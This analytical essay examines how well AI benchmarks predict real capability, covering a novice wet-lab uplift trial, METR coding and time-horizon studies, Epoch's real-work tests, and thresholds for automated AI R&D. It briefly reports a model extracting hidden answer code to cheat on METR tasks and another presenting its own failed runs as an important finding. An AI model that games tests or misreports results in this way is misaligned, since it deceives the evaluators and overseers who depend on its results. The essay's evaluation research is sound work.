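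Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table combines the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* with the ratios from the full paper. A ratio above 1 favors the AI group.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
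| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet-only group, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues tested four individual tasks without correcting for the number of tests. Even if AI had no effect on any of them, the chance of at least one significant result would be almost one in five.

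A 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had also compared novices with and without AI on a multi-day laboratory task. The AI users seemed to do slightly better, but with ten participants the difference could easily have been due to chance.

### What nine completions can rule out

Hong and colleagues chose the size of their trial by assuming that 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

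The trial does rule out a very large effect, such as the 40% success rate with AI that the team had planned for. Even if the true rate were only 20%, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer completions in fewer than one in 4,000 trials.

A doubling is much harder to exclude. If 4% of novices could finish with the internet alone and AI raised this to 8%, a group of 77 with AI would still produce four or fewer completions about a quarter of the time. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

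Whether the trial rules out dangerous uplift depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. It rules out that mid-2025 models turn most beginners like its participants into competent virologists within two months. It can't rule out that the models double a small success rate, which might already be unacceptable because a great many people could try.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI's effects on the different tasks are related but not identical, and that some participants are better than others at every task. When a task has few successes, its estimate depends more on the other tasks. This is the same idea as shrinking a surprising result toward what similar treatments usually achieve.

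On this analysis, AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. If 20% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, the best guess would be that 28% could do it with AI, but anything from 15% to 52% would be plausible. I think this is a better guide to the typical effect than the comparison of four completions with five. It is still less trustworthy than a planned analysis, because the team chose the method after seeing how few people finished.

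Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks other than pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so one early lead can carry through to later steps. A second model, based on how far each person got, gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress.

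Those steps are surrogate endpoints too. In molecular cloning, the AI group was ahead at every step except the last, finishing the task. AI users requested materials sooner, but they took just as long to request the right ones.

### What forecasters had expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's main result while it was under way. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median answers.

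| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. There were only 17 virologists, so the gap between the groups may partly be chance.

The virologists did better than the superforecasters on one point, which was how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, very near the pooled estimate for the core tasks (1.32), while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists' big mistake seems to have been overestimating how easily a beginner can do laboratory work at all, perhaps because experienced people forget how long it took them to learn.

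The forecasters also estimated the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for people who had overestimated the AI group's success rate by a factor of five, but it makes sense if they think most of the risk comes from people other than chatbot-assisted novices.

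The forecasters would take a positive result more seriously. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster would put the probability of such an outbreak at 0.7%.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what would happen if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasters gave a figure between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, and they probably agreed so closely because they had all just seen the same result. After overestimating the models of 2025, they may now be underestimating later ones. Parry and colleagues point out that AI's benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

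### Why the exam was a poor guide

#### Hands-on skill

The most popular explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A model can describe how to handle cells, but it can't guide someone's hands. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation because a video can show a technique that is awkward to describe.

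The results for the individual tasks do not fit so well with the idea that lack of manual skill was the main obstacle. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which depends heavily on careful handling and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. It did not help at all with molecular cloning, even though people can do one stage of that task entirely on a computer. More than half of the internet-only group also learned to grow cells within eight weeks, well above what Hong and colleagues had anticipated.

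Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. By their estimate, a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They regard such diagnosis as a real barrier for novices, and the difficulty of basic manual techniques as a poor basis for security.

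Jia and colleagues' evidence is mainly that many people have basic laboratory skills, including thousands of students who enter an annual synthetic biology competition. But most of those people had teachers. In the trial, where nobody had a teacher, about three in ten of the AI group never managed cell culture, and more than four in five never produced the virus. Jia and colleagues are right that a lack of practice won't stop everyone, but the trial shows that it stops many people, at least for a couple of months.

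#### Poor questions

The participants may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. The VCT's questions come from experts, who know which details to include, whereas a beginner whose cells have died may not know which of their recent steps to mention. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph would often have been the easiest way to show a model what had gone wrong.

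Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that the heaviest AI users did best in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. We might expect them to have done best if elicitation were the whole problem. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial benefit from heavier use, and people who are struggling may also ask more questions. The AI users' confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

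#### Wrong advice

The third possibility is that the models were wrong. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a policy research institute, reviewed the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the stage of molecular cloning that needs no laboratory skill, in which participants chose which pieces of DNA to join and how.

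Sixty people in the AI group requested materials, but only 29 of them had an approach that could have worked. The notebooks show that 27 used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. The original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 as having requested the right materials, but many had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. Since only 12 people completed the task, the original count made it look as if nearly everyone had a good plan and most then failed at the bench.

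Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have succeeded however well they carried it out. Among the 29 with a workable plan, 41% finished, about twice the rate under the original coding (12 out of 56, or 21%).

The 41% success rate may overstate how well the others would have done with the right plan, because the people who chose it were probably more capable in general. If all 60 had chosen the right plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have completed the task, or a third of the AI group. In the internet-only group, 18% completed the task.

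Only 18% of the AI group produced the virus. Better advice on cloning therefore could not have raised the share completing all three core tasks above 18% unless it also led more people to produce the virus, perhaps by leaving them more time for it.

The reanalysis also weakens the finding that AI users progressed further through the steps. One of those steps was requesting the correct materials, and people could pass it even if they also requested several wrong ones.

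Wrong advice and poor questions are hard to separate in practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled badly written questions much worse than 2026 models do. A beginner could therefore ask a vague question and get a confident wrong answer, with no way to tell it was wrong. The same beginner might get a good answer today, because the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that hindered participants in 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect future trials to find more uplift.

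I find their account of the cloning task convincing because it rests on what people wrote in their notebooks at the time. I am less sure how far it applies to the rest of the trial, since they chose this stage partly because they expected AI to be good at it. SecureBio's researchers also helped create the VCT, so they have some stake in showing the exam measures something useful. Better advice is also a surrogate endpoint. We know the newer models avoid these mistakes, but not how many more novices would complete the work.

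### Whether trained users matter more

Everyone in the trial was a beginner, but the first people AI helps do something dangerous may well have some training. Trained people can ask precise questions, recognize bad answers, and use bench skills that a model can't supply. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why trained scientists have reported good results from working with AI in the laboratory, while their own participants gained so little.

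Tests of written plans offer some support. In early 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students questions about creating biological threats, with or without access to GPT-4. With AI, the experts scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a later test by Anthropic, PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, but even their best plans had flaws. Anthropic's 2025 trial of weapons planning, which influenced its decision to tighten its safeguards, also measured plans rather than laboratory work.

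Small groups of trained people could matter as much as large groups of novices. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt a project and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, which adds five successes on average. AI would add the same number if 25 trained biologists attempted the project and it raised their chance from 40% to 60%. A trial of novices would be very unlikely to detect the first effect, while a trial of trained biologists could detect the second with about 80 people in each group.

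One weakness of this argument is that someone who already has a 40% chance of success is dangerous without AI, so much of the risk they pose doesn't come from the model. There are also far fewer such people than novices, and the reason to worry about novices has always been that AI might increase the number of capable people. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would want to cause harm, which a laboratory trial can't measure.

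Motivation also limits what we can infer about novices. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide motivated users toward biological weapons. The trial's participants were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the program, and were not allowed to study at home. A determined person could work on the problem for a year. But that person would have to find the equipment and materials, which the trial provided, and carry out the whole project, whereas participants practiced each part separately.

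Nobody seems to have run a controlled trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in the laboratory. This is probably the most useful experiment the field lacks, and it might cost less than another trial of novices because fewer participants would fail.

### The evidence on late-2026 models

Most of the recent evidence still comes from exam questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* places Beam among the highest-scoring models on the VCT's text-only questions, on which experts score 21%. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at life-science research, also lists virology troubleshooting questions among its safety tests. Since the best model had already outscored 94% of experts by spring 2025, a higher score in 2026 adds little to what we know about how useful a model is to a beginner.

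SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. It found the model highly capable on biology benchmarks but not a distinct step up from earlier models (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Models may still be improving, since a test they already do very well on can't show much further improvement.

Developers have begun to build tests that look more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. Older benchmarks often use the clean charts and images that scientists select for publication, but a beginner's results are more likely to be blurry, contradictory or from a failed experiment. A model that does well on these tasks should be better at helping someone whose experiment has gone wrong, if that person gives it the data.

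OpenAI also had an outside company, Sequitur Research, test how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model had to design experiments with harmless organisms, operate simulated instruments and recover from mistakes, in a project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. OpenAI adds that it doesn't yet have a threshold for a worrying result. Without one, developers can use the test to compare models but not to decide when to strengthen their safeguards.

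If a model can run laboratory equipment itself, a novice's lack of manual skill and vague questions matter much less, and the 2025 trial becomes a poor guide to the risk. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility that few novices could get into. In a separate exercise, two experts in pandemic science found the model weak at coming up with new biological threats from open-ended prompts.

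Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating AI safety tests like any other experiment, by asking what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. By that standard, the late-2026 results support the claim that models know more and give better advice than in mid-2025, but not yet a particular figure for how many novices would succeed with a model's help.

Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial as models improve, but no repeat with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Another trial of the same size, with about 76 people in each group, would almost certainly detect a dramatic effect, such as a rise in the success rate from 6% to 25%. A trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, four times as many as in 2025, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 12%.

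## AI coding and AI research: from passed tests to finished work

A coding test can include most of the job, whereas a virology exam leaves out the laboratory work. The model gets a real software project with a bug and has to write the fix a programmer would have written. If any benchmark has high predictive validity, it should be this kind.

The best known is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, which is a bug report or request filed by a user, and the project's code from that time. The project's programmers later fixed the issue and wrote tests to check the fix. The model gets the issue and the code but not those tests. It submits a set of edits to the code, called a patch, and an automated grader runs the tests. The patch passes if the tests that failed without the fix now succeed and the tests that already succeeded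 still do.

The benchmark's creators had people screen out problems whose tests would reject a valid fix, so the grader seldom fails a good patch. It can more easily pass a bad one, because tests check only what whoever wrote them thought to check. A patch can pass even if it fixes the reported case but not similar ones, or leaves code that nobody else on the project can follow.

### What maintainers would accept

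An open-source project's maintainers decide which patches to merge into its code. In March 2026 METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how many AI patches maintainers would merge. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects and showed them 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The research group Epoch AI had run the models, so the study avoids a problem seen on leaderboards, where some developers have published only their best attempts.

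Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the automated grader. The other 31 had failed it, and METR included them to look for good patches that the grader had wrongly rejected. METR found one among the 27 issues those 31 patches covered.

Reviewers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To avoid blaming the models for rejections that human programmers would also have received, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50%.

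The maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score after this adjustment, compared with 35 points before it. These gaps imply that the average model solved about 58% of issues according to the grader, but maintainers would have merged its patch for only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but a gap remains across the whole range.

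Some rejected patches had only stylistic faults, such as wordy code that ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not solve the problem, despite passing the tests. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, two Anthropic models from 2025, was in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments from a maintainer and tries again. Better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on new patches, though METR helped the models by telling maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include tests.

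The study shows clearly that the benchmark overstated how many patches were ready to use, but not whether the gap between the automated score and the maintainers' acceptance rate was growing. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automated score (standard error 5.5). That difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counts only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the automated score.

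### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR had already compared people working with and without AI in a randomized controlled trial in the first half of 2025. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). After finishing, they still believed that AI had reduced their working time by 20%.

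The best models of the time could solve 40 to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. A simple calculation shows how a tool that succeeds so often can still waste time. Suppose a task takes T hours by hand, the AI succeeds with probability p, and the developer spends c hours writing instructions and checking the result. If the AI fails, the developer does the whole task by hand. Then

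expected working time with AI = c + (1 − p) × T

The tool saves time only if p is greater than c ÷ T. For a two-hour task with one hour of instructing and checking, the AI must succeed more than half the time. At a 30% success rate, the task takes 2.4 hours on average, 20% longer than without AI, and at 70% it takes 1.6 hours, 20% shorter.

These numbers are invented, and a failed attempt is often partly useful, but the example shows why a modest improvement in a model can turn a slowdown into a time saving. Whether a developer saves time depends on the model's success rate on the developer's own tasks, judged by the developer's own standards. METR's study of maintainers suggests that this rate is well below the benchmark score.

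### The second trial and its missing control group

METR began another experiment in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI helped.

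The change for the returning developers is more informative. If we treat the two trials as independent, the difference between 19% longer and 18% shorter is a little over twice its standard error, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. The first trial was sound, but by early 2026 it was no longer a good guide to the tools people were using. METR now thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025.

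METR can't tell by how much, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Another completed none of the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI.

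Leaving out even one such task can greatly change the measured saving. Imagine nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand and 9.5 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI saves about 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the researchers will find a saving of only 5%.

METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. It is harder to tell which way other problems bias the estimates. Some developers worked on something else while an agent (a model that carries out a multi-step task by itself) was running, so METR couldn't reliably measure how long each task took. Some chose different kinds of task because AI was good at them, and time saved on a task that nobody would otherwise have done is worth less than it seems.

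*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, by the blogger TFD (2026), reanalyzed the data METR released. The overall time saving was 6%. It was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour and 5% on the others, so their predictions were somewhat informative. The developer who seemed to benefit most saved 25%. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the ones with the largest savings, which raised the estimated overall saving to about 20%. TFD chose those assumptions to favor a high estimate, but the true saving could be higher still, because the missing tasks might have had far larger savings than any in the data.

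Widespread use will make this problem worse. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI economists and outside collaborators, describes use of the coding agent Codex as nearly universal inside the company. Researchers there can find few colleagues who work without it, and those few are probably unusual in other ways too.

Once a treatment becomes standard, medical researchers usually compare a new drug with it instead of a placebo. METR could partly solve its problem in a similar way by letting developers use AI on every task and assigning last year's model to some tasks and this year's to others. That would show how much the newer model adds, but not how much AI adds in total. METR is also considering shorter, better-paid experiments and ones in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks.

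### Time horizons and what they leave out

METR's best-known measure of progress, the 50% time horizon, is a task length instead of a percentage score. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

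To calculate the horizon, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records their times. The suite had about 230 tasks in March 2026, according to METR (2026), and each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. A simple form of this curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If b is 1, a model with a 40-hour horizon will succeed 80% of the time on ten-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR publishes the 80% horizon but not the 99% one, which would require many more tasks and very short ones.

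A 50% average success rate also hides large differences between tasks of equal length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on a third of the tasks near that length, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users who learn which tasks a model can do will get much better results than the average.

By 2026, the test was becoming too easy for the newest models. When METR (2026) introduced an expanded suite in January, it acknowledged that few of the tasks were too hard for them. By May, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, it published an update based on a suite with longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model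 from 2026, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour horizon would be more than 17 times as long as GPT-5's, or about four doublings in little more than a year.

This does not mean that GPT-6 Astra can do half of what an employee does in a week. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. The people whose times METR used for comparison were also new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Models do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. Faisal reports that in the November update no model matched people on work that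 depends on judgment.

A model can also pass a test without doing the work. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended so heavily on how METR treated the cheating attempts that the result was hard to interpret. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who can't improve a blood test by tampering with the laboratory equipment, a capable model can sometimes tamper with its own test.

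### Real work at a research organization

To better gauge how models would perform in deployment, Epoch AI tested them on work its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. Graders scored the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In October 2026, the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

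Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results. A score of 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements first. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It limited the length of their responses so tightly that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An employee who noticed the mistake would have to rerun the experiment.

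Epoch repeated the tests in November with the next version of each model. Kelly Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

We can treat each upgrade like a drug trial, as Schultzberg does with changes to AI products. Both upgrades raised the benchmark index. Anthropic's also raised the score on real work by about 17 points, while OpenAI's did not change it. Two upgrades are far too few to measure trial-level surrogacy, and hand-graded scores on a small set of tasks are noisy. Still, these results are a reason to be wary of using a benchmark index to choose between two leading models.

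This is partly because an index averages different skills. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Lee, reports that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points on the overall index but trailed it by three on software engineering. An organization that needs software should look at the software engineering score, but one that needs clear charts may find no relevant benchmark.

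Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. But when Epoch gave the same model many examples of its house style and asked for a more complex graphic, the result was too cluttered to use.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI has more data on real work because its researchers give agents tasks all day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the agents finish without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

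These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks went from 26% of the total to 72%, overall success would still rise from 23% to 46%. But researchers may also delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

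EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. By the earlier formula, a three-hour monitoring task is worth delegating if instructing and checking the agent takes less than about two hours and 20 minutes. For a three-hour task with a 25% success rate, the limit is 45 minutes.

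OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. In a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff to keep access to the best agents for three months. But the developers in METR's first trial also thought AI was helping them, so such opinions are weak evidence of the size of the benefit. The amount of use is no better a measure. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per researcher per day, but also that researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment.

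### Whether models can choose the right experiment

Poor judgment might keep AI from speeding up research even if it could write all the code. In Epoch's tests, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI researchers said in interviews that humans had come up with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex had helped produce key insights for the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas. These are a few insiders' impressions, and they don't show how often an agent's ideas turn out to be right.

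A benchmark of research skill could easily miss poor judgment. It needs a result that can be scored, so its tasks would usually specify what counts as progress. The work at Epoch included deciding what counted as an important result. A model may be excellent at searching for a better training method but poor at detecting when its experiment is broken.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

AI companies watch these measures partly because they treat automating their own research as a dangerous capability threshold. Models that speed up research could help build better models, which would speed it up further and leave people less time to make each generation safe.

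Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

It is hard to tell from the evidence whether AI has doubled the speed of Anthropic's research. The company's public report in August said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the best estimate just below 2 and suggested that this was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. No available method is precise enough to distinguish 1.97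 from 2, so a safety decision should not depend on whether the estimate is above or below 2.

METR estimates that by October Anthropic was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had in the past, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. It ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but had no comparison group of researchers working without AI.

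Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

METR's measure is also a surrogate, since it tracks how quickly Anthropic's models improve on well-defined tasks. If AI is especially good at helping to raise that kind of score, research could appear to be accelerating more than it is. But a company that waited for proof of acceleration on the true endpoint, better models for every kind of work, would learn about the threshold only after crossing it.

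Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude leads, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude provided some of the ratings behind these figures, so they have some of the problems of an unblinded trial. Still, generous grading is unlikely to explain the entire increase.

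### A stable discount or a delay

Benchmarks may overstate how useful models are in real work by a stable factor, in which case forecasters should always discount benchmark results by about the same amount. Or usefulness may lag behind benchmark results, and the lag could be shrinking, in which case models will soon do in practice what they now do on tests.

METR's study of maintainers fits either reading. The adjusted acceptance rate was a little under 60% of the automated score. But the automated score was rising by more than two points a month in that sample, so the 24-point gap also amounts to a delay of about ten months. The two readings lead to very different forecasts once models reach the top of the benchmark. If the factor is stable, maintainers would accept about 55% of the patches from a model that scores 95%, whereas if the delay is ten months, they will accept about 95% of the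 patches from models released ten months later. The study ended with the models of late 2025, and repeating it with those of late 2026 would be an inexpensive way to find out which forecast is better.

Task lengths allow a second comparison. The table applies the time-horizon formula to OpenAI's success rates, with b set to 1 and the midpoint of each range used as the task length.

| Delegated tasks | Success in March | Implied horizon | Success in October | Implied horizon |
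|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 0.9 hours | 46% | 2.6 hours |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 0.9 hours | 35% | 3.2 hours |

On this rough calculation, the horizon for real research tasks about tripled in seven months, doubling every four to five months. METR's horizon grew at a similar rate, doubling every 3.6 months, but it is now more than ten times as long, at about 40 hours compared with about three.

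When horizons grow exponentially, a constant ratio between two horizons is equivalent to a constant delay. A thirteenfold difference is a little less than four doublings, or slightly more than a year at 3.6 months per doubling. METR's past measurements suggest a similar delay, since GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours in August 2025, close to what OpenAI's agents seem to have managed on delegated work in October 2026.

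The comparison has weaknesses. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and they know their own projects, so a three-hour task for them might take one of METR's contractors much longer. That would account for some of the gap. But an error that stayed the same from March to October would not affect the growth rate, which matters most to a forecaster.

These figures don't show the delay shrinking, although they are too rough to reveal a small change. Time savings could still catch up suddenly. If a tool succeeds slightly too rarely to make up for the time spent checking its work, a small improvement is enough for it to start saving time. This may have happened to METR's returning developers between the two trials.

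For work like METR's tasks, then, a forecaster should expect the best benchmark results of late 2026 to greatly overstate how useful agents are at the time, but to be a reasonable guide to what agents will do unaided about a year later. Forecasts about work that depends on judgment have much less basis, because neither METR's time horizons nor OpenAI's success rates measure judgment separately. A company deciding whether its models are close to automating research should not treat the gap between benchmark results and usefulness as a margin of safety. If real-work horizons keep doubling every four or five months, a company whose best model seems to have a tenth of the horizon needed to automate research would have a model that reaches it in about 15 months.

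## AI hacking: from contest puzzles to real networks

Coding benchmarks tend to overstate what models can do in real projects at the time of the test. Hacking demonstrations seemed to do the same in 2024, when researchers announced that GPT-4 could attack real software, and security specialists dismissed the result. But by late 2026, models could do far more than the researchers had reported. Early demonstrations of hacking may therefore have understated what followed, the reverse of the pattern in drug development.

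### GPT-4 and fifteen published flaws

Attackers usually get into a system through a vulnerability, a mistake in software that lets outsiders do something its makers did not intend. Once the makers know about it, a public database normally lists a short description. Many organizations are slow to install the fix, and until they do, an attacker can read the description and try to work out an exploit, a way to use the flaw.

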